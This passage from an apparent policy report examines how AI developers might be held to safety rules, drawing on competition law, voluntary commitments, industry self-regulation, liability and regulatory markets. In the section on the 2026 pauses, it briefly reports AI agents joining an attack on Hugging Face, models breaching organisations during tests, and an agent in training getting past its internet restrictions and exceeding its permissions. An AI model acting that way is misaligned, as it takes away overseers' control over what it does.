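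The risk of exposure can deter firms from skimping on safety, much as a penalty would. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that ignores safety may be found out, after which nobody adopts its product. If the only firm to skimp in the two-firm example faced the same risk, then with L at 2, taking care would be the better choice once the chance of exposure passed 5/14, or about 36%. Independent audits might make exposure that likely.

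Customers also have to care about what the auditor finds. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts may keep using a cheaper model even after reading a bad report on it, because the worst harms would fall mostly on people outside the firm.

### Agreements between rivals

The two firms could protect themselves with a contract under which a firm that skimps pays the other 6. A firm that skimped alone would then get 6 instead of 12, and both would be careful. But competition law may prevent the firms from making such a contract if the promise is to slow down.

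In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between leading developers to delay their products looks a lot like an agreement to restrict supply. A safety motive may not protect such a pact. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors cannot justify a restraint under the Act by arguing that competition is itself unreasonable.

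Authorities have reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to go slowly. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An outsider might struggle to tell such agreements from a sincere safety pact, because in both, competitors promise not to get ahead of one another.

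Competition law allows a developer to pause on its own, and competitors can usually share safety research or write common tests. How a court would treat a joint pause is less certain. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and Congress could exempt a joint pause by statute. A binding rule avoids the problem because obeying the same law is not an agreement between companies. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has warned companies not to use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

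### Safety frameworks that refer to competitors

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

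Other developers had given themselves similar flexibility. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and noted that they would protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provided similar protection.

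These clauses are good evidence that the companies recognise the problem, but not that any of them has relaxed a safeguard because of it. Conditional promises can even support cooperation, because a developer has less to gain from carelessness if it knows its rivals will respond by relaxing their own precautions, as in the repeated version of the two-firm game. But with six developers, one careless company can release the other five from their promises.

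### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more joined later. They promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally and to protect model weights from theft. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended these promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

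*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have protected their weights well without describing how, since publishing the details could help thieves. The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that companies broke them. Even a perfect score would not show that a company had changed its behaviour, because it might have promised only what it was already doing.

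The accord of 29 September 2026 is even less specific. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so the "Joint Commitment" that some commentators discuss is the same one-page document. It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

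The accord's wording affects how enforceable it is. The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects to "believe" and "should". Its author, who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, would have insisted on "will" or "shall". The accord's last sentence, quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, is firmer and states that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

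The FTC could probably enforce part of this under its power to act against deceptive business practices. Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't* explained in 2023 how this power applies to voluntary promises. The FTC judges a company's claim by the overall impression it would give a reasonable consumer, including anything it implies. It has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. State authorities have almost identical powers.

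Under this approach, the FTC could easily act against a signatory that claimed to have an outside auditor but never hired one. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, because the accord does not define the word. The Cato Institute asks who would decide this, and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. For a first offence of this kind, the FTC generally obtains an order against the deceptive conduct and can seek fines if the company later violates it, so the expected penalty in the two-firm example may well be less than 5.

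It is also unclear how willing the FTC would be to bring such a case. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to avoid theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI could write product reviews, according to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*. However, the agency still pursues companies that make false claims about their AI products, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, and a broken safety promise could count as a false claim. Ferguson has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies.

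Enforcing only what companies have promised could penalise careful developers. A developer that publishes exact commitments takes on legal risk because the FTC can check them. One that promises only "robust" controls takes little such risk, and one that promises nothing takes none. Even if the FTC enforced every promise, the accord would not slow the race between laboratories. It sets no limit on how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as before.

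### Chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have run voluntary programmes long enough for researchers to measure the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that it adopted in 1989 and required its members to follow. In its early years the programme had no independent audits, and the association did not expel members that did not comply.

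King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used emissions data that about 3,600 plants, belonging to some 1,500 firms, had reported to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some firms join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

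Firms chose whether to join the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and still found that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they estimated that the programme reduced accidents in the same industry by about 69%. One explanation is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and may kill its workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If that is right, the voluntary programme worked only where L was large.

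The American nuclear industry had an even stronger reason to cooperate. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, its executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere. Federal law also required every operator to help pay compensation after a major accident at another operator's reactor. By the end of the year the operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

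*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a study of INPO based on interviews and industry documents, takes its title from this shared exposure. INPO's inspectors regularly visited and graded each plant. The institute kept the grades from the public but showed them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to face colleagues whose businesses depended on its performance. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much of this drop was due to INPO, because there were no reactors outside INPO to compare with and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also become stricter after Three Mile Island.

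Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO relied heavily on the NRC, because pressure from other companies worked much better once a public body had shown that it could close a plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing letter, and senior executives soon left.

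Nuclear operators also faced less competition than AI developers do. In the 1980s most were regional monopolies, and state commissions set their prices. A careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one, so the 4 in the two-firm example was close to zero. Skimping would have saved an operator only the cost of safety, so L needed to exceed 3 rather than 7 to make care worthwhile. INPO is therefore better evidence about industries in which firms share the consequences of an accident than about those in which they also compete for customers.

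### The pauses of 2026

Developers voluntarily stopped some of their work in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

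At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The title of Transformer's article on Anthropic's February policy change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, turned out to be premature.

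OpenAI stopped more work in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

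These decisions show that voluntary restraint is possible despite competition. In the meantime, though, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th, so OpenAI probably gave up some business. Mark Zuckerberg has cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns to suggest that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary.

But in the two-firm example, firms also hold back when L is high enough, and L had almost certainly risen. Another break-in would have come during a Senate inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face and an FTC investigation of the industry. OpenAI could also have lost customers, or the government could have restricted its models as it had restricted Anthropic's. The timing fits this explanation. The main pauses at both companies followed incidents involving their own models and covered the kind of work that had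 gone wrong. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it restarted its largest training run.

The companies could have acted the same way for other reasons. Their leaders may have been worried about what their models would do next. To a business customer, a model that exceeds its permissions is defective, so delaying GPT-6.1 Astra may have been ordinary quality control. A long pause by a company with no recent incident, while its rivals moved ahead, would be much harder to explain by self-interest.

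On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in its operations and called for coordination on the pace of development. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, ANI reported. Embedded evaluators burden a developer far less than a pause does, so this promise was fairly easy to match. The evaluators could still make later promises more credible, because a company would learn sooner if its rival broke one. Fudenberg and Koh found that shorter detection delays make restraint easier to sustain.

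One experiment suggests that fear of an accident may not be enough on its own to keep developers careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on 338 people who were put in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. People in the 90% group chose unsafe development about as often as those in the 60% group.

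The players paid more attention to their opponents. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and people playing for small stakes are only a rough guide to companies with boards and lawyers. Setbacks affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test a danger that both sides share. But if developers behave similarly, the restraint of 2026 may not last once one of them falls behind, even if accidents remain just as damaging.

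## Whether private bodies can make binding rules

The argument for public authority assumes that private bodies cannot cover companies that refuse to take part. Several private bodies appear to do so already. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit professional society, writes safety rules for boilers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by its member firms, regulates American stockbrokers. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require businesses that accept their cards to protect card numbers from thieves, under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). They divide the four tasks as follows:

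| | Acceptable risk | Methods | Checking | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASME boiler code** | ASME committees, if the state adopts their code | ASME committees | Inspectors from states, insurers and other agencies | States |
| **FINRA** | Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and FINRA | FINRA and the brokers | FINRA | FINRA, with review by the SEC |
| **PCI DSS** | Card networks | Card networks | Outside assessors, or the merchants themselves | Card networks, through the merchants' banks |

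### Boilers and brokers

More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The United States had about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then set up a five-man board, which published its boiler laws in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. ASME, a private body, published its own code in 1915, and most states later wrote it into law.

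ASME cannot punish a manufacturer that ignores its code, but a state that has adopted the code into law can. Even where no law requires it, manufacturers have a reason to follow the code because buyers rely on it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court described ASME's codes as "only advisory" but noted that a product that failed them was at a great disadvantage in the market. States also control which edition applies. Wisconsin, for example, planned to amend its own rules to bring in newer editions, according to a report to its legislature.

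Brokers have to obey FINRA because federal law bars most of them from dealing with the public unless they belong to an association registered with the SEC, and FINRA is the only general one. Its punishments depend on this control over who may work in the industry. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect a $1 million fine from a firm it had expelled, so a broker who leaves the business can ignore a fine. In 2024 another appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably forbids a private body from putting a firm out of business without government supervision.

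### Payment cards

PCI DSS is a much better counterexample, because the card networks did not need a statute to make it binding. Five of them agreed on the standard in the mid-2000s, and they enforce it through a chain of contracts. A shop needs a bank to process its card payments, the bank needs the networks, and the networks hold the bank responsible for the shop's security. After hackers broke into the American retailer Genesco's systems in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's banks about $13 million, and the banks passed the charge on to the company.

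A private body, like a public one, can compel unwilling companies to follow its rules if it controls something that every company able to cause the harm the rules address has to buy. A shop can avoid PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, by taking only cash, but then it has no card numbers for anyone to steal. The standard therefore covers nearly every business that could expose card data, including those that would rather not comply. Courts enforce the contracts behind it, but no official chose its requirements.

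The networks also had a good reason to use this power, because it protected their own business and that of the banks they serve. American law limits a credit-card holder's loss from fraud to $50, so banks and merchants pay for most of it. The networks had less reason to consider the cost to small shops, which had no vote on the rules.

### Whether suppliers could bind AI developers

A supplier would need a similar hold over AI developers and a similar reason to use it. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models, but Google trains its models on chips of its own design, and Chinese developers can buy from Huawei. The tightest bottlenecks are further up the supply chain, where Taiwan's TSMC manufactures advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. But these companies are several steps removed from most AI developers, and a chip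 keeps working after it is sold, however its owner uses it.

Engineers could in principle build chips that somebody else can monitor or disable, but Dean Ball opposes this. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a forum post about his plan for AI, quotes him warning that such controls would put a security weakness into all frontier AI hardware and give rival countries more reason to develop alternatives.

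Cloud providers can cut off a customer much more easily, but Google, Meta and xAI have their own data centres. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have also invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, so they would be disciplining companies whose growth they profit from. A provider that acted alone might only lose the customer to a competitor, while providers that acted together could face an antitrust case for organising a boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against clothing makers who refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The guild enforced its rules with its own inspectors and tribunals, and the Court counted this against it.

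Chip makers and cloud providers would not normally have to pay for an epidemic that somebody caused with the help of an AI model, and they earn more by selling more computing power. After the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions that it could still sell there. This was legal, but it suggests a chip maker would be reluctant to impose limits of its own.

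Insurers began inspecting boilers because they pay for accidents. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* exempted boilers that insurers inspected from the state's annual inspection if the insurers' rules conformed to the Commission's. Insurers could also learn from a long record of boiler explosions, about 200 a year in the 1880s, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. An insurer has little reason to prevent losses beyond its policy limit, and it may refuse to cover a disaster large enough to bankrupt it. The developer could then go without insurance unless the law required it. If it did, insurers could hold a position like that of the card networks, but their power would come from the law.

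### Liability

Courts can also set a standard without a legislature or an agency writing one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) calls liability America's current default way of governing frontier AI. Someone harmed by a model can sue its developer for negligence, and a judge or jury decides whether the developer took reasonable care. The court in effect sets the acceptable level of risk, but only after the harm and only for that case. Developers choose their own safety methods, and the victim's lawyers check them by demanding internal documents. Although private people start these cases, the court that compels the developer to pay is a public body.

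In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of negligence. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. In the earlier example, a $2 billion safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so omitting it would be negligent. But a developer worth $500 billion would still save its shareholders money by omitting it.

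In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in which courts would add punitive damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose the same developer also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident that does $100 million of damage. To make the developer face the full $10 billion of expected harm, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for that accident. The developer could afford this, but the award would be a thousand times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the damage would be constitutional, so the proposal would face serious legal obstacles.

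Ball mainly objects to making developers pay for what their customers do. He points out that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and that a court would struggle to say which misuses of a general intelligence its developer could not have foreseen. He also expects lawyers to pursue the richest company instead of the most culpable one. For example, a Chinese start-up made the AI agent Manus, but it ran partly on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic would have been the easiest target for anyone Manus harmed. Most cases end before trial and set no precedent for other companies. Victims receive only about half of the compensation, and the rest goes to legal fees and other costs.

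Uncertain liability can also drive insurers away. Ball writes that by the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford insurance, or sometimes could not get it at all. The federal government eventually created a separate compensation scheme for vaccines. Ball still accepts that courts can respond to harms as they occur, and he often prefers this to laws about hypothetical harms.

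### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes leaving most regulation to private regulators under government supervision. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system could regulate. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, license several private regulators, and require every company in the field to hire one. The regulators would write the detailed requirements, check compliance, and use government-granted powers to penalise breaches. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), explains that the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they achieve public goals. Any regulator that missed the government's goals would risk losing its licence.

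For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator could analyse data from its clients' cars to find dangerous behaviour before it caused a crash. The government would compare accident rates among the clients of different regulators and suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator with poor results.

Performance is harder to measure for biological weapons, because regulators can't wait for attacks to happen and then count them. Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model does not help people make such weapons. At least at first, these experts would also define "high confidence", so they would decide much of what counts as acceptable risk.

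The system could also help developers that sell in many countries. A private regulator could obtain licences from several governments, and a developer could then deal with one regulator instead of many. Each government could still set its own outcomes. But the system would not bind a developer in a country that chose not to participate.

Hadfield and Clark expect the government to save effort by supervising perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. Frontier AI has too few developers for the government to save effort this way. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that competition between regulators would be difficult in a field with only two or three companies. Six developers might support three regulators with two clients each. Each regulator could then lose half its income by offending one client, which would make it hard for regulators to be strict.

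Ball takes much of his plan from Hadfield and Clark, but he would let developers decide whether to join. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish security and safety standards and audit their clients once a year. A certified developer would gain protection from tort lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. California's SB 813 proposed a similar arrangement. The protection in Ball's plan would not extend to other kinds of law, or to harm from the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI could therefore still have faced a lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests.

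This bargain is most attractive to companies with a lot to lose in court. A start-up with few assets, or a foreign group that gives its model away, has little reason to join. Ball describes his aim as "a modicum of order" and does not claim that his plan would control all AI development. Because the plan is voluntary, it could not supply a universal baseline on its own.

### Verifiers who depend on their clients

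If companies choose and pay their own verifier, the verifier may lose business by being strict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose which agencies would rate them and paid the fees. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. But the agencies may have misjudged house prices, as many investors did, rather than relaxed their standards to win business.

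Bond ratings from the 1970s are better evidence that who pays for a rating affects it. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the grades the two agencies gave the same bonds. Moody's grades were higher on average until Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared.

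The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when verifiers are even less independent. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who represented the agency while Boeing paid their salaries. Congressional investigators later found that 39% of respondents to a 2016 internal survey had reported undue pressure. A company could also deceive an outside verifier. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software involved in both crashes.

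Hadfield and Clark instead blame these failures on poor government supervision, because rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and the FAA had too little money to oversee Boeing properly. If they are right, private verification can work, but the government has to pay for enough experts of its own to supervise it.

*Liability for Misuse of Models* reports that Ball cites AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, as an example of a successful regulatory market. To join, a company must hire one of several competing advisers, who confirms that it meets the rules and reports breaches. *Post-Listing Performance and Private Sector Regulation* (Gerakos, Lang and Maffett, 2013) found that AIM companies performed worse and failed more often than similar companies on conventionally regulated exchanges. This may be partly because AIM attracts riskier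 businesses.

To discourage leniency, Ball proposes that if the government revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer the certifier had approved would lose its legal protection. Even a careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. Ball admits that this penalty is crude. It might also fail when a certifier has many clients, because the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball also suggests limiting certifiers' financial ties to developers and the number of their staff who come from the industry.

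*Liability for Misuse of Models* would expose certifiers to more risk by requiring them to put up capital they could lose. They would also have to publish their methods and results. Developers would carry insurance and remain liable for large losses. Ball mentions $500 million as a possible limit on developers' protection, while the post suggests roughly $50 million to $70 million.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested a more direct remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund, and recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories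 they audited reduced their pollution. A government could assign AI verifiers in the same way, but this would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on, because developers could no longer choose their verifiers.

### Standards as a weapon against competitors

A private standard-setter can also be too strict with a company that has no influence over it. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. It then lost an important customer to a newer company, Hydrolevel, whose device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the part of the boiler code that covered these devices. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for a boiler insurer.

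James and Hardin met over dinner, as a lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court, and helped plan a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would satisfy the code. ASME, unaware that Hardin had helped draft the letter, passed it to him. His reply in effect declared such devices unsafe, and ASME sent it on its own letterhead.

Hoke (2011), in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*, recounts how McDonnell & Miller used the reply to turn customers against Hydrolevel. ASME later clarified that a delay was acceptable if the fuel still stopped in time, but many buyers had already lost confidence. Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law and went bankrupt before trial. In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, reasoning that ASME was best placed to prevent abuse of its reputation. ASME had to pay $4.5 million and has since changed how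 its committees answer such questions.

An AI standards body could have the same problem if its experts came mainly from the largest developers. They could, for example, interpret a security requirement so that no downloadable model could meet it. They might have a sound reason, because a developer cannot recall a model that people run on their own computers, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the committee was protecting the public or its members' sales. Companies can also press a public agency to exclude their competitors, but agencies usually have to publish their reasons and defend them in court. Hydrolevel won its case in the Supreme Court eleven years after the letter, too late to save the company.

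### Where private bodies need public power

Private bodies have been most successful at choosing methods. ASME's engineers could also set the acceptable level of risk for boilers with little controversy, because nearly everyone agrees that boilers should not explode. Hadfield and Clark think AI standards involve decisions on which people disagree much more. They give the example of a technical standard on bias from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which measures bias with statistics, whereas courts treat discrimination as a question of law and evidence. How much risk of an epidemic to accept in return for faster medical research is at least as contentious. People also cannot easily challenge decisions that they have to pay to read. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of ISO's AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

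Private inspectors can check compliance well if they would lose money in an accident, as boiler insurers would, or if someone other than the client chooses and pays them, as in Gujarat. Enforcement is harder to leave to private bodies. FINRA can enforce its rules because Congress made membership compulsory, and the card networks can enforce theirs because merchants need them. No supplier has both that much control over AI developers and a strong financial reason to use it. A binding rule for AI would therefore probably need government power, but legislators could use that power simply to make developers buy insurance or hire a licensed verifier.

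## How performance standards work

Whoever writes a binding rule has to decide how much of the method to leave to the companies. Dry plants beside a railway track can catch fire, for example, and tall ones can block a driver's view. A regulator could deal with this hazard through three types of rule:

- A design standard prescribes the equipment, technique or procedure. The railway might have to mow a strip on each side of the track every April and August.
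- A performance standard states the required outcome and leaves the means to the railway. It might have to keep plants three feet from the track, whether by mowing, spraying weedkiller or hiring a herd of goats.
- Management-based regulation obliges the railway to analyse its own risks, plan against them and follow the plan. It might have to find the stretches where fires are most likely, write down what it will do about each one, and then do it.

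An inspector would enforce the design standard by checking the mowing records, and the performance standard by measuring the grass with a tape measure. Management-based regulation takes more skill to enforce, because the inspector has to judge whether the plan is good and whether staff follow it.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish types of regulation by the stage at which the government intervenes: when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its work produces results. Food safety is one of their examples of intervention at the planning stage. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry processors to list the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where they could control them, and set a limit for each point. Because the processors choose these limits themselves, they partly decide how much risk is acceptable, although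 they still break the law if they ship contaminated meat. Some rules of this type demand even less, such as one in Massachusetts that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less of them, but not to carry it out.

According to the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, some regulators call management-based rules "performance-based," even though these rules set no limit on risk. The same chapter adds a fourth type, general duties and liability, under which a firm pays if the final harm occurs. This type includes the negligence lawsuits discussed earlier.

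### Differences among performance standards

The railway example comes from *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), a summary of a workshop of American officials and researchers. The paper contrasts a loose standard, under which plants must not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", with a tight one, under which plants must stay at least three feet from the track. The tight standard is easy to check, but a dead tree four feet away meets it and can still burn. The loose standard covers the tree, but the railway and the inspector may disagree about what counts as a fire hazard, and the railway may not find out who is right until it is fined. The phrase "reasonable precautions" in the draft Senate bill on AI is similarly vague.

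Performance standards also differ in how a regulator checks whether a firm has met them. A sensor in a factory chimney can measure emissions continuously. But nobody can safely test how many people would escape from a burning office block, so designers use computer models to predict this. These models cannot cover every possible fire, and modelers have to assume how people will react to an alarm and decide what temperature is tolerable on the escape route. Some workshop participants worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm sincerely interprets its data and models in whatever way makes its own design look safe. Laboratory tests of car exhaust fall between measurement and prediction, because they measure real emissions under artificial conditions. Volkswagen exploited the difference between those conditions and real driving.

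A regulator can set the required level by asking how much risk is acceptable or by asking what existing technology can achieve. The resulting limits may differ widely. Suppose the public would accept a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an explosion at a chemical plant, but the best available equipment only reduces the chance to 1 in 1,000. A limit based on acceptable risk would close the plant, while one based on feasibility would let it run at ten times the acceptable risk. If the equipment could reach 1 in 100,000 instead, the feasibility limit would be stricter than the public demanded, and perhaps needlessly expensive. Feasibility limits also give companies more influence over the level of risk, because companies usually know best what their equipment can do.

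A performance standard's target can be close to the final harm or far from it. An aviation rule could require airlines to prevent injuries from crashes, or it could require enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly. The broader target leaves more choice to the airline, but people may die before anyone knows that the airline has missed it. A narrower target can be checked earlier. For example, the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) notes that British regulations require offshore oil installations to have lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board. An inspector can count the places before an emergency, but can't tell from the count whether workers could reach the boats through a fire. Extra places also don't prevent fires.

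To use a narrow target well, a regulator has to understand how the target relates to the final harm. The link between mercury from power stations and neurological illness, for example, is fairly clear. Industrial disasters are harder because they can result from many combinations of smaller failures, so regulators sometimes watch for warning signs instead. For instance, a plant with many unplanned reactor shutdowns may be badly run, even though a shutdown is not dangerous in itself.

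In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) adds the question of who has to prove compliance. This matters most when the evidence is a prediction. While experts disagree about a plant's safety, the plant can keep running if the regulator has to prove that it is too dangerous, but must stay closed if the company has to prove that it is safe enough.

### When a performance standard dictates the method

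A rule that states only an outcome can still leave companies little choice if the regulator also dictates how to calculate whether they meet it. Suppose a fire code requires that everyone be able to leave a building before smoke fills the stairs. An office holds 600 people, and 60 people a minute can go down each staircase. If smoke takes five minutes to fill the stairs, 300 people can escape by each staircase, so the building needs two. An architect proposes sprinklers and sealed doors that would keep the smoke out for ten minutes, so one staircase would be enough. But if the regulator requires everyone to use a formula that fixes the time at five minutes, the architect still has to add a second staircase, just as if the code had prescribed it.

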